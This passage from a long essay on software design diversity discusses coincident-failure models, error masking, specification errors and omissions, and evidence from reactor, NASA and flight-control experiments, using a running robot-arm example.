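The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

For example, suppose A's programmers have a difficulty of 0.3 on 1 percent of inputs and 0.001 elsewhere. B's programmers have the same difficulties, but a different 1 percent of inputs is hard for them. Programs written by each method still fail as often as before. Two programs written by different methods fail together on about 7 inputs in a million, compared with 16 if their failures were independent and 901 for two programs written by the same method.

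Mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θAθB] can't exceed the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still be worse than the better of those two pairs, for instance if B's programs are much less reliable than A's. The guarantee applies only to pairs. For a majority vote among three programs, Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct three equally reliable methods that do worse together than three programs from a single method.

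Some of Almeida and colleagues' pairs of human and AI programs showed negative covariance, but it is hard to plan for. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) describe the ideal as two processes whose weak points fall on different inputs, and add that developers seldom know their methods' strengths and weaknesses in that much detail.

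The formula also applies when the second person checks the work instead of repeating it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies it to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a certain kind of flaw in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. The probability of an undetected flaw is E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t). If b and t both rise with the same underlying difficulty, the covariance cannot be negative. The paper also warns that two generative models may "share the prior that determines what counts as difficult", meaning that their training has given them the same expectations.

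### Error masking

Inputs can also differ in difficulty because of how a program combines its intermediate results. Peter Bishop and F. D. Pullen came across this effect in nuclear reactor shutdown programs written separately by teams in England, Norway and Finland. Researchers took early versions of these programs, made it possible to switch each fault on or off, and measured D for every pair of faults. Most of the high values came from known problems in the requirements. But some groups of faults with little or nothing in common also had high values, which were almost identical within each group.

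The cause was an "or" in one of the outputs, a single bit that was true if any of several conditions held. An error in one condition changes that bit only when all the other conditions are false. Bishop compares the "or" to a shutter that hides internal errors until it opens. Every version computes the same conditions from the same inputs, so the shutter opens for all of them at the same time.

Let P0 be the probability that the shutter is open, which is roughly the probability that the correct output is "false". Suppose two unrelated faults produce internal errors independently, with probabilities a and b. We see the failures at rates aP0 and bP0, and see both together at rate abP0. So

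D = abP0 / (aP0 × bP0) = 1/P0

The error rates a and b cancel out, which is why such different faults had the same D. If the shutter is open for one input in a hundred, D is 100. This is the same 1/q as in the earlier example, because θ is zero whenever the shutter is closed.

"And", "maximum", "minimum" and "if … then" can all hide errors in a similar way. Bishop argues that some masking happens in every program, since any computation that reduces many values to fewer can mask errors. The launch interceptor task contains many "or" operations, and Bishop and Pullen's analysis indicates that masking could produce a D of ten to a hundred there. Knight and Leveson's experiment may therefore have been close to a worst case for this effect. But masking can't fully explain coincident failures, because the NASA sensor programs had little scope for it and their failures still coincided.

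### Authors as a random sample

The theorem assumes that each program is drawn independently. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call this the independent sampling assumption and doubt that real projects satisfy it. Developers often have the same education and use the same reference books, and clarifications of the specification normally go to every team.

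Not all of these break the assumption. If every programmer in the population learned the same geometry, the effect is already part of θ. The assumption fails when an influence differs between projects but reaches both teams within a project. Suppose that in one project out of ten the coordinator sends everyone a misleading answer, after which half of all programmers get a certain input wrong, and that in the other projects nobody gets it wrong. Across all projects θ is 0.05 for this input, so two independent draws would both be wrong in 0.25 percent of projects. But both teams are actually wrong in 2.5 percent, ten times as many.

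Stricter isolation would prevent this, but it could also keep teams from sharing corrections to a faulty specification, each of which removes a likely mistake from every version at once. Salako and Strigini therefore describe isolation as a trade-off, since contact between teams may make failures rarer overall but make it more likely that a failure in one version occurs in the others too. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 partly because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirements.

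### From programs to specifications

Eckhardt and Lee devised their model for programs, but it applies wherever there is a set of cases, a right answer for each and a population of authors. For specifications, the cases are traces, and the right answer is whether the client would accept the trace. θ(x) is then the probability that a randomly chosen author gives the wrong verdict on trace x.

One thing changes in this application. Two faulty programs may produce different wrong outputs, so a comparison can reveal that something is amiss even when neither is right. A formula in temporal logic either allows a trace or forbids it. Two authors who are both wrong about a trace therefore necessarily agree about it. (A specification that prescribes a number for each input would behave more like a program.)

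If one author is wrong about trace x, comparing N specifications on that trace misses the error only if the other N − 1 authors are wrong as well. The chance of this is θ(x) raised to the power N − 1:

| θ(x) | 2 authors | 3 authors | 5 authors | 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

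Adding authors protects well against mistakes that a minority of them make, but poorly against mistakes that nearly all of them make. Where θ is 1, every author makes the mistake, so adding more doesn't help, and their unanimous agreement is indistinguishable from agreement on a correct answer.

The three formulas for the robot arm show how this works. Consider a trace in which someone is in the zone from the start and never leaves, and the arm never moves. The owner would presumably accept this. Author B's formula allows it, but A's and C's forbid it, because the ordinary "until" requires the zone to become clear eventually. Comparing A with C on this trace would not reveal the mistake, even though C also made a different one by leaving out the G. Adding B would reveal it, but a majority vote would still give the wrong verdict, two to one.

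Eckhardt and Lee's warning about majorities applies here too. With θ = 0.6, a single author is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three 65 percent and a majority of five 68 percent. But all five are wrong only 8 percent of the time, so a comparison would usually show a disagreement that someone could take to the client. Eckhardt and Lee considered such a high θ "perhaps highly unlikely" for programs. It is easier to imagine for specifications, because the client may never have mentioned the point.

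Having only two verdicts also prevents some errors from coinciding. An author is too strict when they reject a trace that the client would accept, and too lax when they accept one that the client would reject, so the two kinds of error can't occur on the same trace. Bishop reports the same effect in the reactor programs, where one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and its counterpart in another program only a wrong 0. If one group of authors were only ever too strict and another only ever too lax, an author from the first group would never be wrong on the same trace as an author from the second, but most authors probably make both kinds of mistake.

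The table depends on the assumption that authors are drawn independently from all the world's authors. Two logicians who trained in the same department and heard the client in the same meeting are not, so they would share errors more often than you would expect from a θ for all authors. θ also varies with the population. A machine operator might not make a mistake that every logician would make.

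The averages over inputs apply less well to formulas. In the program experiments, an input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Software that compares two formulas can search all possible traces, and a single trace on which they differ, however rare, is enough to reveal a disagreement. This makes comparison more powerful than E[θ²] suggests, since two authors with overlapping mistakes may still disagree on some trace outside the overlap. The averages also assume that every trace has a right answer, but the client may not have decided on one for some traces.

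Masking also matters less if software does the comparing. All three robot-arm formulas hold on any trace where nobody enters the zone, whatever comes after "implies". If engineers checked the formulas against recorded days at the factory, and visitors came on one day in a hundred, every mistake about visitors would stay hidden on the other 99. Unrelated mistakes would then tend to show up on the same days, with a D of about 100. A search over all traces can construct a day with a visitor. If that search finds no trace on which a mistake changes the verdict, perhaps because another clause already forbids the same histories, the specification as a whole still means what its author intended. The mistake will matter only if someone later changes the other clause.

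## Faults in the shared document and cases that everyone omits

A fault in the shared document can make a case hard for every author. The safety engineer wrote of the robot arm, "When a person enters the zone, the arm stops until the zone is clear." This sentence may be wrong. If the owner wanted the arm to stay still until somebody pressed a restart button, every programmer who follows the sentence will build an arm that restarts by itself. It may be ambiguous, since some readers will think the zone must clear eventually and others won't, which is how authors A and B could arrive at different formulas. It also omits what the arm should do if a sensor fails, because the engineer never thought about that.

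Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, distinguish errors from ambiguities by the number of versions they affect. An error in the specification reaches every version whose programmer follows it correctly. An ambiguity leads some programmers to implement an instruction one way and the rest another. To imitate both in finished programs, Voas and Kassab pick one instruction, such as the rule for computing an aircraft's altitude, and find the code for it in each version. They then shift the result by the same amount, in every version to imitate an error and in a random selection of versions to imitate an ambiguity. If the shift changes the outcome of the vote, engineers should make sure that the instruction is right. Voas and Kassab could not easily imitate an incomplete specification, presumably because a missing instruction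 has no code to shift.

What a comparison can expose depends on whether the project has several programs or several formal specifications:

| Source of the error | Several programs from one specification | Several formal specifications from one client |
|---|---|---|
| The document is wrong | The programs agree and are all wrong | The specifications differ if another author understood the client correctly |
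| The document is ambiguous | The programs differ if the programmers read it differently | The specifications differ if the authors took the client's words differently |
| Nobody thought of the situation | The programs may differ by accident | The specifications usually agree, because none of them covers it |

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites a warning from DO-178C, the main assurance standard for airborne software, that any work completed before the versions diverge remains a possible source of common errors. Writing several specifications makes the versions diverge earlier, but they still share the client's words.

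### Two experiments with reactor software

An experiment at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, West Germany, produced three versions of a program that shuts a reactor down when conditions become dangerous. The versions were written in three languages from one specification. Bishop reports that 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. If those 10 were among the original 12, testing had removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the specification faults. We would expect this if the testers had worked out the correct results from the same specification as the programmers.

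The main defects in the specification were gaps and ambiguities, which left the programmers to make their own choices. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault. Comparison with the third version could have exposed these faults, but a majority vote would have selected the wrong answer whenever both faulty versions gave it.

The English, Norwegian and Finnish programs in which Bishop and Pullen discovered error masking came from the Project on Diverse Software (PODS). Bishop, Esp and colleagues explain in *PODS* (1986) that the project simulated a normal development process. Each team carefully developed and tested its program, and then the researchers ran the three programs against each other to find any remaining faults.

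The programmers were experienced, and all seven faults found in this final comparison came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, not from mistakes in design or coding. Five faults affected one version each and the other two affected two versions each, so at least one team had avoided each mistake.

A re-run of the project later exposed a mistake that this comparison had missed. Comparing the new programs with each other revealed 31 of 33 distinct faults. The researchers then ran the finished programs against the original ones, which they had regarded as perfect, and found that the originals shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. This check also revealed the other two faults, though one of them might not be a fault on a reasonable reading of the specification.

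The researchers in the re-run examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed. Two other experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program. Comparison found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. Bishop suggests that the different rule may explain part of the gap between these results and the re-run's. Relying on a majority is especially risky when the document is ambiguous, because the one program that disagrees may be the only one that follows the intended meaning.

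### What misled the NASA programmers

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that seven of the faults in the NASA project with 20 sensor programs were common, but only two of those were difficult to find. Both came from ambiguities in the specification. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, divide the faults more finely and trace each to a cause.

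In the most widespread fault, 15 of the 20 programs left out some of the calculations for sensors that had failed before the program started. Vouk and McAllister blame unclear wording, possibly an ambiguity, together with the programmers' unfamiliarity with the application. If someone had checked one of these 15 programs against another of the 20 picked at random, there would have been a 74 percent chance that the other had the same fault.

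Whether the two programs would also have given the same wrong answer depended on the values their variables happened to start with. A variable that a program never sets keeps its starting value, which is often zero. With zeros, most of the 15 programs wrongly declared that the whole system had failed and returned an acceleration of zero. When the researchers used specially chosen starting values instead, one program still returned zero because its own code reset the variables. Comparing programs using several different starting values is therefore an easy way to expose calculations that everyone has left out.

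The specification was also ambiguous about how many of the six comparisons between sensor faces had to fail before the program looked for a bad sensor. Seven programs started looking after two failures, and two started after one. Comparing programs from the two groups could have exposed the ambiguity.

A third group of faults involved an extreme case that many teams never checked. When every sensor had failed before the start, seven programs crashed, six of them because they divided by zero. The other 13 programs did not crash, so comparing a faulty program with another picked at random would have exposed the problem about two times in three.

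Vouk and McAllister list 26 faults that tended to make programs fail together. They attribute 11 mainly to incomplete analysis, which includes failing to see every condition that can arise, and 10 to gaps in the programmers' knowledge. None came from typing errors. Poor communication, such as an unclear specification, was the main cause of the other five and contributed to six more. A clearer document would therefore have prevented only some of these faults. Vouk and McAllister thought that a formal specification might have prevented gross misunderstandings, but that most of the subtle errors would have remained.

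### Answering one team's question for everyone

If one reader notices an ambiguity, the project can remove it for the others. In Avizienis's procedure, the coordinating team can send an answer either to the team that asked or to every team. When a question reveals a problem in the specification, the coordinators send every team a revision.

The six-language flight-control study at UCLA was the first to use the full procedure. Besides the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, Knight and Leveson list five found by later testing and six found by code inspection. According to Bishop, only two of these 93 faults were common faults that came from the specification. One was due to illegible text, and the other arose because a team did not act on a change. The researchers then tightened the procedure to prevent both problems.

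The total is low, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that the share of identical faults was much higher after acceptance. There was one identical pair among the early faults and another among the five that testing found later. Five faults are too few to establish a trend, though KFK's specification faults were also more likely to survive testing than the rest.

In the next experiment, by Lyu and He, no specification faults turned up after acceptance testing. We can't credit broadcasting alone, because the acceptance tests were also far more extensive than in earlier experiments. The specification also seems to have been better, since the teams asked an average of 11 questions each, compared with 150 in the NASA project. At that rate, the 20 NASA teams would have sent about 3,000 questions. Bishop warns that a poor initial specification can overwhelm the coordinator.

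Broadcasting works well against gaps that a few readers notice. Suppose each team independently has a one in ten chance of noticing a certain gap. The chance that at least one team notices it is then 47 percent with six teams and 88 percent with 20. After the broadcast, every team has the correction. But people rarely ask about a sentence that seems clear to them, so a requirement that is wrong but well written may not prompt any questions.

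A wrong answer misleads every team at once, which is the drawback in Salako and Strigini's trade-off. Even a correct change can lead to mistakes. After the NASA programs were finished, the organizers changed the specification to require all 20 to call a voting routine. Vouk and McAllister found mistakes in nine of them, either in where the call was placed or in how the program used its results.

*A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) explains that the organizers of the NASA experiment recruited students from several universities partly because they hoped that different backgrounds would help to avoid correlated errors. In a working paper for the project, Knight and Kelly warned that the entire experiment would be wasted if they could not guarantee independence. But they also suggested giving every student the same textbook and an intensive training seminar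 to make up for differences in education. Their other suggestion was to leave those differences alone and assume that differences in ability would make the designs more diverse.

People who write separate specifications face the same choice when they question the client. Suppose author A asks whether the zone has to become clear eventually, and the client sends the answer to B and C as well. All three can now get this point right, but their formulas will no longer be evidence that the original sentence was ambiguous. If the client answered carelessly, all three will make the same mistake. A project could reduce this loss by withholding all answers until each author has submitted a list of questions. The lists would show which gaps several authors had noticed and which only one had. The number noticed by only one author suggests how many gaps nobody might have noticed.

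### Omissions

An omission is a relevant situation that the author did not consider, so the specification contains no decision about it. Omissions can be hard to recognize because authors also leave things open on purpose, and the text looks the same in both cases.

Comparing specifications catches wrong statements more reliably than omissions, because authors can get a statement wrong in many ways but can leave it out in only one. If two authors both give the wrong limit for the arm's speed, they will probably write different numbers, and a comparison will show that at least one is mistaken. If neither thinks of a speed limit, the comparison will not reveal the omission.

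When the sensor fails, a program has to do something, even if nobody decided what. One program might freeze the arm and another might carry on with the last reading, so a test with a failed sensor could reveal the gap. Comparing programs in PODS could expose omissions in the requirements in the same way. A formal specification, however, allows whatever it does not forbid. If two authors omit the same situation and nothing else they wrote applies to it, both specifications will allow any behavior in it.

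Suppose a damaged sensor reports that *person* and *clear* are both true. All three robot-arm formulas then allow the arm to keep moving, since "stop until clear" requires nothing once *clear* is true. Software that compares the formulas can construct this trace but won't report it, because it looks for traces on which the formulas differ.

A sensor that wrongly reports an empty zone is an even harder case. The values of *person*, *stop* and *clear* are the same as on a day when the zone really is empty, so no formula that uses only these three statements can distinguish the two days. To cover the failure, an author would have to add another statement, such as *sensor working*, and thinking to add it would mean having already discovered the omission.

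Occasionally, a comparison can reveal by chance a case that both authors omitted. Authors A and B disagree on the trace in which someone never leaves the zone. A sensor that gets stuck reporting a person produces the same trace, so an engineer investigating the disagreement might ask what could cause such a long stop and think of the sensor.

A reviewer may not notice an omission either. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a breakdown, with some of its main branches removed. People largely failed to realize how much was missing. The participants were reading someone else's list rather than writing their own, so the study is not evidence about whether different authors leave out the same things.

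### Are omissions the errors most likely to coincide?

If there is only one way to leave something out, omissions should coincide more than other specification errors. None of the experiments measured this directly. The best evidence comes from programmers who overlooked cases, such as those who forgot the 180-degree angle in the launch interceptor task. In the NASA project, incomplete analysis was the largest cause of correlated failures, while typing errors caused none. Nogueira and colleagues found higher correlations on edge cases, which also fits the argument, although programmers can find an edge case difficult even when they have thought of it.

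Other results count against the claim. Eleven of the 20 NASA teams failed to carry out the instruction about 12-bit sensor readings, although it was explicit. That is more than the seven whose programs crashed when every sensor had failed. Many of the coding agents used the wrong circle for a condition that the specification did mention. In PODS, where all seven faults came from omissions or ambiguities, five of them affected only one version. (Bishop does not say how many were omissions, so even this comparison is rough.)

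Experiments may also underestimate the problem, because researchers can count an omission only if somebody has noticed it, whether a programmer, a tester or whoever wrote the reference program. The NASA researchers compared their programs with a "golden" program during certification, and Vouk and McAllister report that this program had a fault of its own. The researchers added five tests to cover what it had missed.

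Most of these experiments also began after the stage at which many authoring errors occur. Knight notes that the NASA programmers did not have to analyse the requirements, because they would receive a finished specification. The experiments therefore show how often people overlook cases while implementing a document, but not how often several people overlook the same case while listening to a client. Omissions are plausibly the most correlated specification errors, but the evidence is indirect and comes almost entirely from programs.

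### A second protection built on a different principle

When several teams program from the same specification, more people examine it. Bishop thinks this is likely to reveal inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions, but if the requirement itself is wrong, the result may be "high conformity to the wrong specification". His alternative is functional diversity, adding a second protection built on a different principle. The two have different requirements, so a mistake in one set need not affect the other.

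Nuclear plants rely on this idea. They can have shutdown rods and borated water to stop the reaction, as well as a concrete containment building. In the Canadian CANDU reactors, two different computer systems control separate shutdown mechanisms. No one has to compare their outputs, because either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

An incident in June 2020 shows how a simple alternative can help when computers fail together. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight-control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, but the pilots applied full manual braking and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known failure of this kind.

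Ashmore and colleagues also suggest a more direct defence against failed sensors. Software can check each reading before using it and replace any out-of-range value with a known safe one. The check would catch a robot-arm sensor that reports *person* and *clear* together, but not one that reports an empty zone when someone is there. It also works only if someone has already thought of sensor failure.

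Functional diversity can protect against a failure that no author of the controller's specification considered. The factory could put a fence around the arm, with a gate and a switch that cuts power to the motor whenever the gate is open. If the sensor fails and a person walks in through the gate, the arm still stops. The switch does not correct the specification, but it can help people discover the omission. If someone enters through the gate while the sensor still reports an empty zone, a log of both signals will show that something is wrong.

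The gate can also fail. If two people go in and the first to leave closes it, the power may come back on while the other is still inside. A working sensor would then stop the arm, and the gate would usually stop it when the sensor has failed, so someone is in danger only if both protections fail together. As in Littlewood and Miller's formula, the danger depends on whether the situations that defeat one protection also tend to defeat the other.

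Some systems have no practical second principle. Bishop gives the example of railway interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, and considers N-version programming a reasonable choice there because the requirements are well established. Even where an alternative exists, its designers may overlook the same situation as the designers of the first system. A maintenance technician might have to turn off both the sensor and the gate switch to test the arm while standing beside it. Neither protection would then work, and neither specification would cover this case if both designers had thought only about normal production.

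## Forcing authors to differ in language, method and background

Two designers can work separately and still overlook the technician who turns off both the sensor and the gate switch. The project could have one of them spend a week with the maintenance crew. This is forced diversity, which means deliberately giving authors different languages, methods or backgrounds so that their mistakes differ.

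Littlewood and Strigini explain that people's mistakes are partly random and partly caused by the task. Separating authors deals with the random part. If one author misreads a word, another who never sees the result is unlikely to misread the same word. But a misleading task will mislead separate authors in the same way, so forced diversity gives them different tasks. Strictly speaking, this makes their work less independent, since a coordinator picks one author's method because the other isn't using it. The coordinator hopes to make their failures less correlated.

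### What a project can vary

Avizienis lists what a project can vary: the programmers' training, experience and location, their algorithms and data structures, and their development methods, languages, tools and tests. A project can set different requirements for each stage, including writing the specifications. Avizienis assumes a single set of user requirements, so the list leaves out the documents that authors read and the people they talk to. Anyone who suspects an error in the client's account would want to vary those sources as well.

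| What differs | Example for the robot arm | Mistakes that might then differ |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | Temporal logic and algebraic equations | Misused operators |
| Method | Listing what the arm does in each state, or starting from possible injuries | Forgotten cases |
| Source documents | The engineer's sentence and a file of accident reports | Errors copied from a document |
| Training | A logician and a machine operator | Assumptions common in one profession |
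| Organization | The factory and an outside safety firm | House habits and reused text |
| People consulted | The owner and the maintenance crew | Ignorance of situations that only some people see |

Littlewood and Strigini also classify diverse requirements by how far apart they are. Two specifications may express essentially the same requirement in different ways, such as the engineer's sentence in English and in temporal logic. They may require different properties that lead to the same behaviour. For the arm, one author might write rules for when the motor may run, while another describes where people and the arm may be at the same time. Or they may require different behaviour, as with the sensor that stops the arm and the gate switch that cuts its power. Comparing specifications is useful when they are supposed to produce the same behaviour, although someone may first have to relate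 the two vocabularies. If the behaviour is meant to differ, a difference between the specifications doesn't indicate a mistake.

### Three notations, one author

Of the nine experiments Bishop tabulates, the study John Kelly and Avizienis presented in 1983 used the most specifications. Programmers worked from a specification in English, OBJ (a formal language for defining operations by equations) or PDL (a semi-formal design language that mixes fixed keywords with ordinary prose). They wrote 18 programs, all in the same programming language, and Kelly ran them on 100 input cases. Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults, meaning similar mistakes in different programs.

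According to Knight and Leveson, a single program failed on 27 percent of the cases on average, and a group of three failed on 20 percent. The improvement was small mostly because the programs were unreliable. If equally unreliable programs had failed independently, a majority vote among three would still have been wrong on about 18 percent of the cases. Nobody tested for independence, and the averages combine all three notations, so they don't show whether groups with one program from each notation did better than groups from a single notation.

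A more basic objection is that one person wrote all three specifications. Knight and Leveson thought that versions might avoid common design faults only if their specifications were redundant and independent, and the independence of these three was "syntactic only". If their author misunderstood the users, the same misunderstanding could appear in the OBJ, PDL and English specifications. Avizienis's own description of the three as "derived together" supports the objection.

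Still, using a single author is reasonable for studying notation, because differences between the specifications are more likely to come from the languages than they would be with three authors. However, an author who writes the OBJ version first may notice a gap and fill it in the English version too. We can learn something from the experiment about the effects of notation, but very little about what a second author would catch.

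Bishop's verdict on this experiment and PODS, which used two specifications, is that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by omissions and ambiguities. Bishop does not separate the effect of OBJ from that of PDL. It is easy to see how equations could help. An author might describe the arm with an operation `next` that takes the arm's present state and an event, and returns the new state:

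`next(moving, enter) = stopped`

Software can then list the combinations for which the author has written no equation. One might be `next(stopped, enter)`, where a second person walks in while the arm is already stopped. An author writing an English sentence about "a person" gets no such prompt. The equations also leave less room for the kind of doubt that "until" caused among the robot arm's three authors, because each equation names the state that follows. But the software can only combine states and events that the author has already named, so if there is no event for a broken sensor, it won't list any missing equations for one.

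Avizienis saw another advantage in formal notations. Engineers can test an executable specification for hidden defects before anyone starts programming. With the equations for the arm, the client could simulate an afternoon of visitors and watch what the arm does.

### Programming languages make little difference

Meine van der Meulen had far more programs to work with. Miguel Revilla supplied them from the Online Judge, a website where people around the world submit solutions to programming problems. The collection covers more than 1,500 problems. For each problem van der Meulen selected, he used software to compile the programs, run them on a benchmark, usually of 2,500 or 10,000 inputs, and compare their outputs with those of a correct program. With so many authors, he and Revilla could compare pairs of programs in the same language with pairs in different languages.

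Mixing C, C++ and Pascal reduced the number of undetected failures, but van der Meulen describes the extra gain as "not very high". Most of the benefit came from having a second program at all. The small extra gain may not be due to the languages, because the contestants chose their own. People who preferred Pascal may have had different teachers from those who preferred C, in which case some of the effect would be due to training.

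The three languages are also fairly similar. A programmer who expects the smaller of two numbers to come first can build that expectation into a program as easily in C as in Pascal. A language that required the author to state which inputs are legal might do more to prevent shared errors.

Bishop's review likewise found that the choice of language had little to do with how often different programmers made the same mistakes, or with how well the programs performed after acceptance testing. Programmers did make fewer mistakes overall in strongly typed, highly structured languages such as Ada and Modula-2, and the most in low-level assembler. Bishop counts two similar faults in UCLA's six-language flight-control study. The next flight-control experiment used a single language, and its 12 versions also contained two similar faults. No such fault affected more than two versions in either experiment.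 The later experiment also had a better procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but using one language evidently didn't prevent a good result.

AI-written programs fit the same pattern, since mixing languages helped them less than mixing models did.

### Which differences should matter

Littlewood and Strigini thought it unrealistic to expect statistics on how well each kind of difference works. There are too many combinations, and even an expensive experiment would show only how one of them performed on one system. Managers can't rely on experience either, because the failures they want to prevent are rare. The alternative is to think through how a decision could affect failures.

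Deliberately varying language, method or background makes the development processes different. That may lead to different programs, which may contain different faults, which may cause failures on different inputs. Only this last difference helps cross-checking, and any step may fail to produce the next. For example, suppose one author writes the temporal logic formula `G(person implies (stop U clear))`, and another, trained to describe what must never happen, writes `not F(person and not (stop U clear))`. The formulas look different but allow exactly the same traces. Both wrongly require the zone to become clear eventually, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

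Luck can also help the project. Littlewood and Strigini imagine two teams that misunderstand in the same way when a loop should end. If one team happens to have added another condition that stops the loop in time on most inputs, the misunderstanding will cause different failures.

Ideally, each author would be strong where the other is weak. Suppose the arm's specification has to settle equal numbers of questions about timing and about life in the factory. A logician rarely gets the timing wrong but knows little about the factory, and a machine operator is the other way round. With invented figures, the chances of a mistake might be:

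| | Timing | Factory | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logician wrong | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Operator wrong | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Two logicians both wrong | 0.04% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Logician and operator both wrong | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

A logician would do better to work with an operator than with another logician, even though the operator is the less reliable author. A second logician would repeat too many of the first one's mistakes about the factory.

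The operator probably can't write temporal logic, so someone has to translate. If the same logician does it, the logician's assumptions may enter both specifications. Littlewood and Strigini warn that similarities can return at a later stage like this, and advise projects to check for them explicitly. Here, a second translator would help, or the operator could judge example traces instead of formulas.

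Managers seldom have such percentages. But a mixed pair is at least as good as the average of the two unmixed pairs, so a manager who can't tell which of two methods is better can use both and be sure of avoiding the worse unmixed pair.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend taking every measure that is cheap, apparently useful and free of obvious side effects. For the rest, they suggest working out which mistakes threaten the system most, starting with the early stages of development, because differences introduced early tend to carry through to later stages. Two teams that use different algorithms will also write different code, so they are less likely to be affected by the same compiler bug. Using different languages does not protect teams that share a mistaken algorithm. Applied to specifications, this suggests varying the people consulted and the source documents before the notation. The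 factors that Bishop lists for the nine experiments include teams, notations and languages, but neither the people consulted nor the source documents.

The effect of varying people's training is harder to evaluate, because projects get some variety by chance. Of the Knight and Leveson programmers who already had a degree, four had studied mathematics, three computer science, and one each astronomy, biology, environmental science, management science and physics. Their failures still coincided, but the task was mostly geometry, and a biologist may have no special insight into whether three points lie on a line. A difference in background should matter more when it concerns the subject of the specification.

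Forcing teams to differ in more ways doesn't always help. Once two teams have different algorithms, different design methods may add nothing, and they could do harm if one team has to use a method it doesn't know well. A coordinator who prescribes the algorithms also has to describe them in the specification, which creates another chance to mislead every team.

### Boeing changes its plan for the 777

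Boeing originally planned diverse software for the flight computers of its 777 airliner, with source code written in three languages. It instead used a single Ada program, which it compiled for three different microprocessors. This account comes from *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* (1997) by Keith Hill, who was Boeing's chief engineer for the aircraft's embedded software.

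The Boeing 777's three primary flight computers turn the pilots' control movements into commands for the rudder, elevators and other surfaces. Bartley (2001) explains in *Boeing B-777* that each computer contains three "lanes" that calculate the same commands at the same time. If one lane's output is wrong, the other two mark it as failed. The three computers also compare their results and use the middle value. According to FlightGlobal, the lanes within a computer have different microprocessors but perform identical calculations.

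Boeing kept the diversity that protects against faulty chips and compilers. Littlewood and Strigini consider different microprocessors essential in airliners, because manufacturers have to buy complex chips known for their bugs. But all nine lanes run programs compiled from the same source, so comparing the lanes does not protect against a misread requirement.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing changed its mind to keep software engineers and system engineers in contact. Hill doesn't confirm this. He writes that both approaches have recognized advantages and disadvantages, and that Boeing judged a single language better "after extended study and much discussion". He adds that the timing of the decision raised Boeing's short-term costs, so an immediate saving is an unlikely motive. He mentions neither separate teams nor contact with the people who wrote the requirements. This omission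 isn't strong evidence against the reported reason, because Hill gave the decision only a few sentences in a reply to a book that had attacked the aircraft's safety. The reason remains plausible, but it rests on the report by Littlewood and colleagues.

Sommerville (2004) describes Airbus flight-control computers with two channels, one to command and one to monitor. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, using different languages. If the channels disagree, control passes to another computer.

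If contact with the system engineers was Boeing's reason, it matters to anyone who wants several specifications. Authors need to question the client even more than programmers do, because they have no finished document to consult. A project can keep authors apart while letting each talk freely to the client. This takes more of the client's time, and an engineer who has just answered one author's question may give the next author the same answer, right or wrong.

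### Better notations and different notations

Bishop doubts that projects should routinely write diverse specifications, because how well they prevent common faults is uncertain and they may turn out not to be equivalent. Bishop expects projects to choose one good method instead, unless someone can prove mathematically that the specifications are equivalent.

Non-equivalent specifications are a problem if a project builds a program from each and votes on the programs' outputs. Bishop's example is a railway interlocking that has to hold back one of two trains. Either choice is safe, but the programs must make the same one. If one specification gives priority to eastbound trains and another to westbound ones, two faultless programs will produce different outputs. A project that aims to find authoring errors, however, looks for differences between specifications, although someone has to spend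 time working out which are harmless. Proving the specifications equivalent would not show that they are correct, since two equivalent specifications can both be wrong.

Different notations produce more of these harmless differences, partly because some things are easier to express in one notation than in another. Ordinary temporal logic doesn't measure time in seconds, so to write "the arm stops within half a second", an author has to decide how much time passes between one state and the next. Another author whose language includes clock time can write the number directly. The specifications may then differ because of the languages alone, or the first author may leave the time limit out.

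A more serious difficulty is that formal notations may help because they are better, rather than because they are different. If authors who use OBJ leave fewer gaps than authors who use English, the best pair might be two authors who both use OBJ. To find out, an experimenter would need several authors for each notation, all starting from the same client, and would compare how often OBJ pairs, English pairs and mixed pairs make the same mistake. If the mixed pairs did better than the OBJ pairs, using different notations would be worthwhile. Kelly and Avizienis could not make this comparison with a single author.

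Authors who use different notations can still misunderstand the task in the same way. Suppose a logician and an algebraist both assume that a person in the zone is someone standing on the floor inside the painted line. The logician builds this assumption into the definition of *person* in temporal logic, and the algebraist builds it into the event `enter`. Both specifications then let the arm keep moving when a cleaner stays outside the line and reaches across it with a broom. Translating either one into a third language would preserve the mistake. An author who had watched the cleaner at work might have defined the zone differently.

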